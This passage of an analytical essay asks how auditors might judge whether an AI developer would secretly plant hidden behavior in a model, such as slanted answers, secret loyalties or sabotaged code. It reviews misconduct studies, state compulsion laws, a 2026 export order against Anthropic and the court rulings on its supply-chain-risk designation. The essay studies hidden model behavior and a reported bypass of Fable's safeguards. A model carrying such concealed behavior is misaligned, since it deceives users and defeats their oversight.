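That is a substantial update, compared with the ratio of 1.1 in the invented Tiananmen example. But a clean record reduces the odds of new misconduct by only about 30 percent. About 65 percent of new offenders have no record, compared with 93 percent of other advisers, a ratio of about 0.7.

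Regulators and employers may watch advisers with a record more closely, which would make those advisers' rate of new offenses look higher. The study also compares similar acts in the same job. An adviser's misleading a second client is closer to the original offense than a company's sabotaging code is to its censoring political answers.

John Griffin, Samuel Kruger and Gonzalo Maturana compared more distant kinds of conduct in *Personal infidelity and professional conduct in 4 settings* (2019). They used customer records hackers had leaked from Ashley Madison, a website for people seeking extramarital affairs. Police officers and financial advisers who used the site were significantly more likely to engage in professional misconduct. The results were similar for people whom the Securities and Exchange Commission had accused of white-collar crimes. Companies whose chief executive or chief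 financial officer used the site were more than twice as likely to engage in corporate misconduct.

Differences between regions, companies and executives didn't explain the relationship. But leaked customer records miss people who had affairs without using the site or who concealed their identity on it. A doubled risk can still be small, so most executives in such a study may have done nothing wrong at work.

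The study's most important feature for AI developers is that it links one deception with another, since people usually hide both affairs and professional misconduct. A developer's published usage ban or its model's open refusal isn't a deception, so the study gives no reason to treat either as a warning. It is more relevant to DeepSeek's undisclosed slanting of answers.

Pressure to meet earnings targets may be another reason why different kinds of corporate misconduct occur together. Aneesh Raghunandan's *Financial misconduct and employee mistreatment* (2021) found that wage theft, the illegal underpayment of workers, was more common when companies had only just met or beaten their targets. Managers under this pressure might break rules in several parts of the business even if they were no less honest than other managers.

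Pressure also seems to explain some of what the technology companies did. Zoom offered its plan after China had cut off its service, and Yahoo complied after losing an earlier case. If pressure matters more than character, a developer's past conduct is a poor guide whenever its circumstances change, and an auditor should give more weight to how much the developer stands to lose now.

None of these studies looked at secret demands from a state, so their ratios can't be applied directly to AI developers. The true ratio could easily be smaller than 5, since a powerful government may get both honest and dishonest companies to comply.

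### Past concealment and conduct when caught

The research on misconduct suggests that auditors should give more weight to a record of deceiving users than to a company's stated values. Companies take public positions whether or not they would plant a hidden behavior. Fewer honest companies make false statements about how their products work, so a false statement should be stronger evidence that a company would plant one. Once Villeneuve had disproved Skype's claim that TOM-Skype discarded filtered messages, the claim was therefore more worrying than the filter itself. xAI's unannounced instruction about Musk and Trump is likewise stronger evidence than Grok's open opinions, at least if the company's leaders knew about it.

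An auditor also has to find out who was responsible for the deception. Yahoo's executives reportedly kept their security team out of the decision, Crypto's owners deceived most of the staff, and the Zoom employee allegedly deceived colleagues in the United States. Many employees at companies like these could have sincerely denied that anything was wrong, but their assurances would have been weak evidence because they weren't in a position to know. It would be more useful to learn whether any executive or employee can change the product without the security team seeing it.

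A company's behavior after exposure can also be informative, but a denial usually isn't, because innocent and guilty companies both issue denials. When Argentina suspected its Crypto machines after the 1982 Falklands War, the company sent an adviser who secretly worked with the NSA. He blamed a different device and called Crypto's main product "unbreakable", and Argentina kept buying. In 1994, Crypto's chief executive went on Swiss television and denied charges he knew were true. According to the CIA's history, the performance "may have saved the program".

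Careful wording can make a denial even less useful. *Yahoo denies surveillance claims amid privacy outcry* (2016) reports that Yahoo called the Reuters story "misleading", and JD Supra reports that Yahoo denied that the scanning system exists. But Fortune (2016) noted that Reuters' sources had said Yahoo took the program down in 2015. Yahoo's denial in October 2016 that the system exists could therefore have been true even if every detail of the story was correct.

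A company gives better evidence when it discloses damaging facts that outsiders can check. Zoom acknowledged that its employee had shared some users' data with Chinese authorities, described the rectification plan, and corrected its earlier blog post about the Tiananmen meetings. It also restricted its Chinese staff's access to its global network and required its American lawyers to approve all government requests. These steps count somewhat in its favor, but they would count for more if Zoom had published them before prosecutors brought charges, since it had been receiving subpoenas since June and had to expect that much of the story would come out.

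### A fairer sample

To measure whether open conduct predicts secret conduct, researchers would have to choose companies before knowing what the companies had hidden. They could classify each company by its public stance, select some at random from each group, and give investigators the same access to every company selected. The investigators would also have to agree in advance on what counts as a hidden act. Otherwise they might call a vague privacy policy deceptive at a company they distrusted and careless at one they liked.

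Governments already hold some of the records needed to test this. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court knows which companies have challenged its orders, and the agencies know which complied without challenging them. If they released all of these records after a fixed delay, researchers could compare how each company responded with what it was telling the public at the time. The records would have to include refusals and withdrawn demands. The Yahoo documents became public only after Snowden's leaks, and one declassified case can't show how other companies responded.

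The sample would also have to be large. If 2 percent of openly resistant companies and 4 percent of openly compliant ones had done something in secret, researchers would need roughly 1,100 companies in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. There are far fewer major AI developers, so a reliable estimate would have to come mostly from companies in other industries.

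## Which laws can force a hidden change, and could the developer say so?

If a state has enough legal power over a developer, the developer's own wishes may hardly affect what it does, as Yahoo's reported email scanning suggests. An auditor estimating whether a developer would agree to a secret demand therefore has to look at the law as well as the developer's record.

The same five questions apply to each country. Can the state order a change to a product, or only demand data? Can it forbid the company to disclose the order? Can the company appeal to an independent court? What are the penalties for refusing? Is the state known to have used this power?

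| Power | Can it change a product? | Can it forbid disclosure? | Independent court? | Penalties | Known use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China: intelligence and cybersecurity laws | Disputed | Yes | No | Fines, detention, prosecution | No published order to alter a product |
| US: foreign intelligence directives | Only to help collect communications | Yes | Yes, but it works in secret | Contempt of court | Yes |
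| US: Defense Production Act | Disputed | Not by default | Yes | Criminal penalties | Threatened against Anthropic in 2026 |
| US: export controls | Indirectly, by blocking access | Apparently not | Yes | Civil and criminal penalties | Anthropic, June 2026 |
| UK: technical capability notices | Yes, to preserve access to data | Yes | Yes, partly in secret | Court order to comply | Apple, 2025 |
| Australia: technical capability notices | Yes, but not a "systemic weakness" | Yes | Yes | Large fines; prison for disclosure | None reported in the law's first years |

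No published order under any of these laws has required a developer to change an AI model's behavior and hide the change from users. China's content rules do require changes to models' answers, but those rules are public. The lack of published orders is only mildly reassuring, because most of the laws in the table would make it illegal to publish such an order.

### China's duty to assist

Article 7 of the *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (National People's Congress, 2017) requires every organization and citizen to "support, provide assistance, and cooperate in national intelligence work" and to guard the secrecy of that work, in the translation quoted by Hoffman and Kania (2018) in *Huawei and the ambiguity of China’s intelligence and counter-espionage laws*. Article 14 lets the intelligence agencies make specific demands for "necessary support, assistance or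 cooperation", as the legal website China Justice Observer summarizes it.

The law doesn't define these words, and it neither mentions nor rules out changes to a product. A few weeks after it passed, Tanner (2017) called the obligations "ill-defined and open-ended" in *Beijing’s New National Intelligence Law*. Someone who obstructs intelligence work or leaks its secrets can face up to 15 days' detention, or prosecution in serious cases. The law lets people complain about officials who exceed their powers, but China has no court independent of the Communist Party to decide such a complaint.

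The Cybersecurity Law separately requires network operators to give "technical support and assistance" to police and state security agencies that are protecting national security or investigating crimes. This duty was Article 28 when the law took effect in 2017, and became Article 30 after amendments in January 2026. The original fine for refusing was at most 500,000 yuan (about $70,000), a negligible amount for a company as large as Alibaba. Losing permission to operate is probably a much greater threat to a large Chinese developer.

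A third set of rules, in force since September 2021, could help the state even if no one plants a flaw. Companies must report a security flaw in their own products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning of it. They may not share unpublished details with foreign organizations other than the product's maker. Chinese agencies could therefore learn of an accidental flaw, and perhaps exploit it, before the product's users know about it.

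In December 2021 the ministry publicly punished Alibaba's cloud division for not promptly telling it about a severe flaw in Log4j, a widely used piece of software. It suspended a partnership with the division for six months. An Alibaba engineer had reported the flaw to Log4j's maintainers, which is normal practice among security researchers. The episode shows that a Chinese company doesn't always put the state first, and that the state can notice when this happens.

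These laws can also affect foreign developers. The US National Counterintelligence and Security Center (NCSC, 2023) warned that the laws may compel Chinese nationals who work for American companies in China to assist Chinese intelligence. An American developer with engineers in Shanghai would need to find out which of them can alter a model.

### Whether Article 7 compels sabotage

Huawei has consistently denied that Chinese law could force it to tamper with its equipment. The Financial Times reported that Huawei commissioned a legal opinion from Zhong Lun, a Beijing law firm, and submitted it to the US Federal Communications Commission. Zhong Lun argued that no Chinese law authorizes the government to order a manufacturer to install backdoors. Article 7 requires cooperation only "in accordance with the law", and Article 8 requires the intelligence agencies to respect people's lawful rights.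 On this reading, an agency can demand only the kinds of help that another law allows.

Donald Clarke, a specialist in Chinese law at George Washington University, wrote a reply of more than ten pages in March 2019. He found Zhong Lun's case unconvincing, according to remarks quoted in the blog post *Huawei*. He objected to Zhong Lun's reading of the statutes and to the assumption that the lack of a statutory power would stop China's security agencies. He also acknowledged there that Jacques deLisle, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, had submitted a statement largely supporting Huawei's position.

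Others doubted that Huawei's legal advice was independent. Sinopsis' *Lawfare by proxy* points out that Zhong Lun's founding and managing partner was also a deputy Party secretary. Huawei's publicity in Poland also cited a review by the international law firm Clifford Chance as an independent legal opinion, although the review carried a disclaimer that nobody should treat it as a legal opinion on Chinese law. These facts give good reason to discount the endorsements, but they don't refute Zhong Lun's argument about the text of Chinese law.

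Jeremy Daum, a researcher at Yale's Paul Tsai China Center who translates Chinese laws, takes a position between the two. He reads Article 7 as a general statement of duty, not as a special power to commandeer companies. But he thinks the argument over its wording matters little, because Chinese officials have plenty of other ways to pressure a company.

The disagreement between Zhong Lun and Clarke depends largely on what it means for a statute to leave something out. A law that never mentions backdoors probably doesn't authorize them if courts hold officials to their written powers, but the omission protects nobody if no court will do so. Zhong Lun could therefore be right about what the law says even if Clarke is right about the risk.

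Suspicion of Chinese suppliers also predates Article 7 of the National Intelligence Law, which dates from 2017. In 2012, a congressional investigation concluded that Chinese law would apparently oblige Huawei and ZTE to cooperate with requests to use their systems for malicious purposes, though it did not conclude that any security breach had occurred. Repealing Article 7 would therefore probably reassure very few such investigators.

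The Chinese government has denied that it makes such demands, but its denial, like most companies' denials, is weak evidence either way. Zhang Yesui, a vice-minister of foreign affairs, told reporters that China asks its companies "to strictly abide by local laws" abroad, according to the Financial Times.

It would also help to know which kind of cooperation people mean. Williams (2020), in *Beyond Huawei and TikTok*, argues that American concerns about Chinese technology companies are "multidimensional" and hard to reduce to discrete risks. A demand for a foreign user's chat logs fits the ordinary meaning of "assistance" in intelligence work fairly well. A demand to make Qwen write weak code for American defense contractors fits less well, so even someone who thinks Article 7 covers chat logs needs a separate argument that it covers sabotaged code.

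The law's one well-documented effect was to hurt Chinese companies. The Cipher Brief (2024) describes dozens of strong reactions abroad, including Australia's 2018 ban on Huawei and ZTE equipment, and says the law drew attention to the role companies had to play in espionage. Beijing could have kept its leverage and avoided much of this suspicion by never writing the duty down.

### What American law can compel

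American law gives the government separate powers to collect data and to direct production. The main data power is section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets the government target foreigners abroad without individual warrants. Brookings' *A key intelligence law expires in April* (2026) describes how section 702 relies on compelled help from American communications companies. They must provide the information, facilities or assistance needed to collect the communications and protect the secrecy of the operation.

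"Assistance" can include engineering, since the government reportedly got Yahoo to write a scanning program under a surveillance order. A directive might therefore require a chatbot's operator to build a tool for extracting a foreign user's conversations. It would be much harder to argue that a directive could require the operator to make the chatbot mislead that user, because misleading someone isn't a way of collecting their communications.

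In 2024 Congress broadened the definition of who must comply, adding other businesses with access to equipment that carries or stores communications. Critics argued that this could dramatically expand surveillance, CyberScoop reported. The change may matter less for AI developers than for businesses such as data center landlords, because a company that runs a chatbot was probably covered already, and a company that only publishes open weights doesn't hold its users' conversations.

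Section 702 was automatically repealed on June 12, 2026, but directives issued before then stay in force until they expire, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026). Sledge (2026) reports in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* that collection can continue until March 17, 2027.

A developer that received a directive in May 2026 would still be bound by it, and by its secrecy, in December. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court can still hear a company's challenge and hold the company in contempt if it disobeys. Some commentators have suggested that companies might now refuse to cooperate, but the Congressional Research Service notes that in 2008 the court rejected a similar argument about an earlier expired law.

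The FBI can also use a national security letter to demand certain customer records without a judge's prior approval, and it usually forbids the recipient to mention the letter. These letters can't require a company to change a product.

A much older statute, the All Writs Act, lets federal courts issue orders that help them exercise their other powers. The FBI relied on it to try to make Apple write software for unlocking iPhones. In one case, a magistrate judge in New York refused, writing that the government wanted the court to "give it authority that Congress chose not to confer". Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, treats these cases as the closest analogy to forcing a developer to retrain a model.

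### Forced retraining under the Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, gives the government a stronger basis for such an order. Its best-established power lets the president move government orders to the front of a company's queue. Its broader, largely untested powers let the president allocate materials, services and facilities on conditions the president considers necessary for national defense, and make companies accept contracts. When Hegseth threatened Anthropic with the Act in February 2026, it wasn't clear which of two demands the government would make.

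The first possibility was that Anthropic would have to supply the same Claude model without its contractual limits on use. The government could argue that this changed only the terms of sale, and Anthropic could answer that it had never offered such a product. Rozenshtein thinks the Act's broad language arguably favors the government.

The second was that Anthropic would have to retrain Claude to remove the restrictions trained into it. A retrained model looks much more like a new product, and the regulations let companies reject orders for items they don't supply unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise. The government could reply that the Act's definition of "services" includes developing critical technology. A court would also have to consider whether training a model is a form of expression. If it is, the First Amendment might protect Anthropic from having to express values it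 rejects.

In Air Force Times' *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum*, an expert named Dodge says the government has never used the Act to make a company produce something it considers unsafe. According to Lawfare, by the end of the week of the ultimatum the administration had apparently dropped its threat to use the Act against Anthropic and moved to designate the company a supply chain risk instead.

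The power is still available. The Defense Production Act was due to expire in September 2026, but Trump invoked it on October 22 to expand petroleum capacity (EconoTimes, *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Support U.S. Petroleum Capacity*, 2026). If the government ordered retraining, Rozenshtein expects Anthropic would comply under protest, because refusal carries criminal penalties, and ask a court to block the order within days.

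Even a successful order of this kind wouldn't by itself create hidden behavior, because Hegseth wanted Anthropic to remove restrictions for a customer who would know about the change. To force hidden behavior into the version of Claude that everyone else uses, the government would have to argue that deceiving the public counts as supplying a defense service. It would also need a separate legal basis for secrecy, such as classifying the contract, since orders under the Act aren't secret by default.

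However, the threat of using a law may be enough to force a change. Rozenshtein quotes James Baker, a former military appeals judge, as writing that in some cases "the availability of potential authority is sufficient leverage" to get a result without using the law. There would then be no order for outsiders to see.

### The June 2026 order against Anthropic

Four months after that threat, the government did use a legal power on Anthropic's models. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. The two share an underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards. Fable was open to the public, while a small group of partners used Mythos for cyberdefense. Researchers at Amazon then found a way past some of Fable's safeguards, and the government learned of their report.

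On June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to obtain a license before giving any foreign national access to either model. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

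The legal basis was new. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Lutnick's letter relied on a power to control emerging technologies and on rules about exports that might reach foreign military intelligence. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that the letter mentioned the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries could deploy the models. But the Commerce Department had long maintained that letting someone use software over the internet, without giving them a copy, is not an export.

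A bill in Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's supporters didn't think the department already had it. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that the order had not gone through interagency review and had not needed to, according to S&P Global (2026).

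The government didn't publish its letter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that Commerce regularly uses such "is-informed" letters to restrict exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and keeps them private. Keeping a letter private doesn't forbid its recipient to discuss it. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the day the order arrived, described the order's terms and said the company disagreed with it. Anthropic could hardly have stayed silent anyway, because hundreds of millions of people had just lost access to a product.

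The outcome is the closest public example of a government using legal power to change how an AI product behaves. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it worked with the government to train a new classifier, a filter for dangerous requests. It stops the technique in the Amazon report more than 99 percent of the time, but also blocks harmless coding requests more often than before. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored Fable the next day.

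The June 12 order stopped Anthropic from offering its models normally until the two sides had agreed on something, but it didn't itself demand a classifier. The new restriction isn't hidden, since users are notified when Fable blocks a request and the request goes to an older model. Anthropic said the change had little value because every other model it tested could produce the same demonstration of an attack. Anthropic had an interest in getting Fable back on sale, but it named the models it tested, so others could repeat the comparison.

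Outsiders know less about the rest of the agreement. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that a June 26 letter partly easing the order said, without elaborating, that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases". DW reports that Anthropic also agreed to detect and address security risks proactively. Lutnick wrote that the government had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests (Fortune, 2026), and a foreign customer might reasonably want to know what that meant.

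There is no evidence that it meant anything more than security. But the same pressure could produce unannounced changes, and some of the process is now not public. The administration finalized a "voluntary framework" for advanced models in early August and declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reported that the public still didn't know which models the framework covers. If an official asked for a change during one of these reviews, users might never hear about it.

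Anthropic had publicly refused the Pentagon's contract terms despite considerable harm to itself, but it obeyed a legal order the day it arrived, even though it thought the order was mistaken. A developer's refusal to sign a contract is therefore weak evidence that it would defy the law.

### British notices and the Apple dispute

Of the laws in the table, Britain's is among those that most clearly allow secret orders to change a product. Section 253 of the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 lets the Home Secretary issue a technical capability notice. Liberty (2026), a British civil rights group, describes these notices as secret orders that make a company change its services so that the state can use its surveillance powers. A judicial commissioner must approve each notice, and a court can order the company to comply.

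Recipients of a Technical Capability Notice may not reveal that they have received one. According to FIPR's *explainer of the issues posed by the Home Office Technical Capability Notice* (2025), the ban applies even to disclosures to the US Congress. An American developer could therefore have to change a product used by Americans and be barred from telling Congress about it.

The known case concerns Apple's Advanced Data Protection, an optional feature that keeps the encryption keys for a user's stored files only on the user's own devices, so Apple can't read the files even under a court order. In January 2025 the Home Office ordered Apple to keep the ability to read them, according to The Record. The Washington Post revealed the order on February 7. Later that month, Apple stopped offering the feature to new British users and gave existing users time to turn it off.

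Apple also challenged the order at the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, an independent body that hears complaints about surveillance. The government wanted to keep even the case's existence and the parties' names secret, according to Leigh Day, a law firm acting for two civil liberties groups. The tribunal rejected that request after a private hearing, as 11KBW's *Julian Milford KC and Raphael Hogarth act for Apple* (2025) reports.

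The government has a policy of neither confirming nor denying individual notices, which iClarified quotes from the case, so the tribunal had to work from "assumed facts". Computer Weekly reported that, on those assumptions, the notice covered all data that Apple's customers anywhere in the world store on iCloud, with or without the extra protection.

In August 2025 the US government announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand on Apple. Computer Weekly's *Home Office issues new back door order over Apple encryption* then reported a second notice, apparently limited to British users' data. Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple’s appeal against Home Office backdoor* reported that the tribunal had dismissed Apple's first case. By early August 2026 Apple had brought another. The public has no official copy of either notice, nearly two years after the first was issued.

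A similar notice might require a chatbot operator to keep the ability to read conversations it had promised to encrypt, which would be a serious secret weakness in the service. But these notices exist to give the state access to communications and data, so they provide no obvious basis for making a model slant its answers or damage its users' code.

Apple also found a way to warn its customers without breaking the law. It could not confirm that it had received a notice, but it could withdraw a feature that it might no longer be able to provide as promised. Privacy International's *PI Apple TCN Challenge* notes that the withdrawal came a few weeks after the leak. Without the leak, many people might have taken the withdrawal for an ordinary business decision.

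### Australia's ban on systemic weakness

Australia's Assistance and Access Act 2018 probably applies more directly to AI developers than the British law does. It covers companies that develop, supply or update software for online services with users in Australia. Officials can seek a company's help to modify a service's characteristics or to conceal that something has been done covertly. When the law passed, a company that refused to comply with a compulsory notice risked a fine of about A$10 million. Disclosing a notice can lead to up to five years in prison.

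The Act has limits that the Chinese laws lack. Officials can't make a company introduce a "systemic weakness", which the Act defines as one that affects a whole class of technology, or stop it from repairing one. They can still ask for a weakness aimed at a particular person's devices or accounts. They can also make a company conceal what it has done, but that power doesn't let them require false or misleading statements.

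A secret loyalty trained into published weights would very likely count as systemic, because it would affect everyone who ran the model. A hidden instruction in the system prompt for one suspect's account might not, because system prompts can differ from one account to the next. Security experts have long questioned whether companies can keep a targeted weakness from endangering other users, but their doubt is more reasonable for encryption, where a tool for opening one phone may open others.

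The government's annual reports for the law's first years recorded mostly voluntary requests and no technical capability notices. Those reports leave out the domestic intelligence agency, whose figures are classified. Companies may also have agreed to voluntary requests because they knew a compulsory notice could follow.

### How Europe turns exposure into a rating

The European Union's 5G toolbox, which member states agreed on in January 2020, calls for governments to assess how likely each supplier of mobile network equipment is to face interference from a country outside the EU. They consider the supplier's ties to its government, its ownership, and whether its home country has democratic checks on what officials can demand. Governments can then keep high-risk suppliers out of the sensitive parts of their networks.

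EU member states, like Australia, can restrict Huawei without first finding a backdoor. In 2023 the European Commission said member states were justified in restricting Huawei and ZTE, but many had been slow to do so because the EU's 5G security toolbox was not binding.

In January 2026 the Commission proposed a revised Cybersecurity Act that would make such restrictions compulsory in mobile networks and allow them in other critical sectors. Under the proposal, the EU could identify countries that pose cybersecurity concerns and restrict high-risk suppliers connected to them. If the EU applied this approach to AI models, DeepSeek's rating would depend much more on the National Intelligence Law than on what R1 refuses to discuss.

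These ratings leave out important differences between products. No later order from Beijing can alter open weights that a European company runs on its own computers, but the developer can change a model overnight if the company uses it over the internet. The June 2026 order showed that depending on an American developer also has legal risks. European users lost Fable because of a decision in Washington, although they knew they had lost it and could find a substitute.

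### Willingness and silence under compulsion

In the formula for hidden behavior, strong legal powers raise P(agrees if asked) for every company, and raise it most for companies that would otherwise have refused. Suppose an eager company would agree to a secret request 90 percent of the time and a reluctant one 5 percent. The eager company is then 18 times as likely to agree, so it is well worth finding out which kind a developer is. If heavy penalties and a hopeless appeal raise those figures to 99 and 80 percent, the eager company is only about 1.2 times as likely to agree.

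These numbers are invented, but the effect doesn't depend on them. Any evidence about a developer's character, including its visible refusals, becomes less useful as the state gains more power over the developer. Such evidence remains useful where the law gives the state no such power, and for requests from the developer's own leaders.

A reluctant company can also go to court, as Yahoo and Apple did, withdraw the product, or close, as Lavabit did. These choices are easier for a company whose owners and staff live beyond the reach of the state making the demand. Apple could give up one feature in Britain and keep most of its business there, while DeepSeek's founder would find it much harder to move the company out of China.

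Secrecy orders can also make a developer's silence uninformative. If developers that have received an order must say nothing, and those that haven't also say nothing, silence has a likelihood ratio of 1. A buyer then can't use it to tell whether a developer has received an order. A government's refusal to confirm or deny individual orders keeps the ratio at 1.

Companies can make silence more informative by regularly stating that they have received no secret orders, and dropping the statement if one arrives. Suppose that 60 percent of unaffected developers published such a statement, and that every affected developer stayed silent. Only 40 percent of unaffected developers would then be silent:

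likelihood ratio = 1 ÷ 0.4 = 2.5

This works only if developers start publishing the statement before anyone makes a demand, and if dropping it doesn't itself count as an illegal disclosure. Developers who receive a demand must also be unwilling to publish a false statement, so a buyer who relies on the statement still has to judge whether the developer is honest.

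## How two courts judged the inference in the Anthropic case

After the Department of War dropped its threat to force Anthropic to supply an unrestricted Claude, it used two other laws to exclude the company from its supply chain as a security risk. Anthropic challenged both decisions, so two federal courts had to consider whether a developer's open refusal could justify fear that it would interfere with its own model. Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on August 27, 2026. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled 2–1 for the Department on September 25.

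### How a contract term became a security risk

American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Lin set out the history in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's usage policy for the Department's work was looser than its commercial policy. It allowed offensive cyber operations, for example, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which Claude might select a target and launch a strike by itself. The Department didn't treat these bans as a security risk at the time, and it gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

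In the fall of 2025 the Department planned to put Claude on a new platform, GenAI.mil. It told Anthropic to remove its usage restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept the two bans. Amodei gave practical reasons in emails to Emil Michael, writing that Claude couldn't yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably and that using it for surveillance could collect more information about Americans than the user intended.

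Anthropic also said that giving up the limits would contradict its "deeply held values". This is relevant to the government's fear because a company with moral objections, unlike one with only practical objections, might want to restrict even a model it considered reliable.

On February 24, 2026, Hegseth told Amodei that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" and that Anthropic's concerns were "understandable", but that other vendors had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the clause. Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced on X that the Department would designate the company a supply chain risk. Hegseth also declared that no military contractor could do business with Anthropic, an order the government later conceded had no basis in statute.

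Hegseth made the formal determinations on March 3. The next morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### The Michael memo

Michael, who was negotiating the contract, also wrote the risk assessment. The four-page memo is dated March 2, one business day after Hegseth announced the outcome. Lin found no other analysis behind the designation she reviewed. The memo combined a claim about AI technology with a claim about Anthropic.

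Michael wrote that AI models are "acutely vulnerable to manipulation". He argued that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation if it thought the Department had crossed a red line, and that Claude could also "drift" as Anthropic introduced new data. The Department would then be operating "a black box controlled by a hostile party", possibly with "hidden biases or backdoors".

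As evidence of hostility, Michael cited the four developments that had raised the risk during the contract talks. The court record adds some detail about all of them:

1. The terms that restricted the Department more than the law does were the two bans, which had applied for as long as the Department had used Claude.
2. Michael later explained that the "approval role" meant having to call Anthropic in real time for an exception to a red line, which the company's leaders had proposed at a meeting in December 2025. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought anything broader. Still, having to phone a supplier in the middle of an operation would be a real problem for a commander.
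3. Anthropic wasn't alone in airing the dispute in the press. Hegseth also made it public, and said the Department wouldn't "employ AI models that won't allow you to fight wars".
4. The questioning of Claude's use during active military operations was a comment by an unnamed Anthropic executive to a software vendor. Michael didn't identify anything the company had done to stop the use, and Amodei told the Department before the designation that Anthropic had no objection to it.

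None of the four developments is strong evidence that Anthropic would sabotage a model. An honest company with the same convictions would probably also have insisted on its terms, offered exceptions and talked to reporters, so the likelihood ratio for each is fairly close to 1. They are better evidence that Anthropic would be a difficult supplier, which a military customer may reasonably care about.

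The government soon narrowed its claim about the technology. In a court declaration on March 17, Michael called it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. Michael's next declaration, a week later, discussed only the risk from new versions. Anthropic presented evidence, which the government didn't rebut, that after delivering the model, the company can't access it, change it or see the Department's prompts.

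The government still feared that Anthropic could "preemptively and surreptitiously alter the behavior of the model" before delivery, to reflect its own moral judgments. That would be hidden behavior in the full sense, and Michael's retreat on the other point doesn't rule it out. But any AI supplier could do the same, so the government's case against Anthropic in particular now depended on whether the Department could trust the company.

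The government added that this risk existed regardless of its contract rights. Lin read this as conceding that Anthropic couldn't have avoided the designation by accepting the Department's terms. The government could still argue consistently that the risk existed either way and that the refusal increased it, but then it had to explain why an open refusal would make secret interference more likely.

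### Two definitions of a supply chain risk

The Department relied on two statutes that define a supply chain risk differently. Congress requires companies to challenge exclusions under section 4713 in the D.C. Circuit, so Anthropic had to bring separate cases.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Defense authorization act for 2011 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
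| Whose interference counts | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that party might do | Sabotage, "maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, "maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
| Result | Lin set the designation aside | The majority upheld the exclusion |

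Both laws require a written finding that the action is necessary to protect national security and that "less intrusive measures are not reasonably available". Section 4713 also requires the agency to give the supplier notice and a chance to respond, but the agency may delay both if an urgent national security interest requires immediate action. The administrative law blog Notice & Comment describes section 4713 as rarely used. According to Courthouse News, Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, told the D.C. Circuit that it was a "never-before-used blacklisting authority".

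The words "adversary" and "subvert" suggest an enemy who wants to do harm. Section 4713 instead uses "any person", which plainly includes a friendly American company, and "manipulate", which one can do to a product's design without meaning harm. However, both lists begin with sabotage and malicious acts. Courts often interpret a general word at the end of a list in light of the specific words before it, so section 4713 could require malice too.

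### Why Lin ruled for Anthropic

Lin thought Congress wrote section 3252 to deal with covert attacks. The Department's own 2012 instructions described the risk as sabotage or subversion by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". A supplier that argues openly about a contract doesn't fit that description, however stubborn it is. Lin wrote that the law's limits would mean very little if officials could apply the label to any company they found too arrogant to trust.

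Apart from that legal ruling, Lin found that the evidence didn't support the Department's fear, even under the most deferential review. She noted that the Department hadn't explained its "inferential leap" from open insistence to poisoned models, and that sabotage would have been a surprising end to months of cordial negotiations. The Department had audited the Anthropic technology it already used, looking for malicious or unintended intrusions, and didn't claim to have found any wrongdoing.

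The Department's best remaining argument was about new versions of Claude. Anthropic can't patch a model like ordinary software. It has to train a replacement, which gives it another opportunity to add hidden behavior. Lin answered that the Department tests every new model before use and decides when to deploy it, so it could decline to install a version it didn't trust.

Lin also doubted that officials believed their own warning. Hegseth had threatened to compel Anthropic to supply Claude shortly before he called the company a security risk. The government later discussed working with Anthropic on its Mythos model in several sensitive areas. An agency may knowingly use a supplier it distrusts when nobody else has an equally good product, so this is weaker evidence than Michael's email of March 4. A new contract wouldn't stop a company willing to alter its model secretly, so someone who seriously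 expected sabotage should have had little interest in finishing one.

The Department had also made procedural mistakes. Its regulations called for a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but the assessment came from Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. The record contained no discussion of which less intrusive measures officials had considered. Lin also held that the government had violated Anthropic's rights to free speech and due process.

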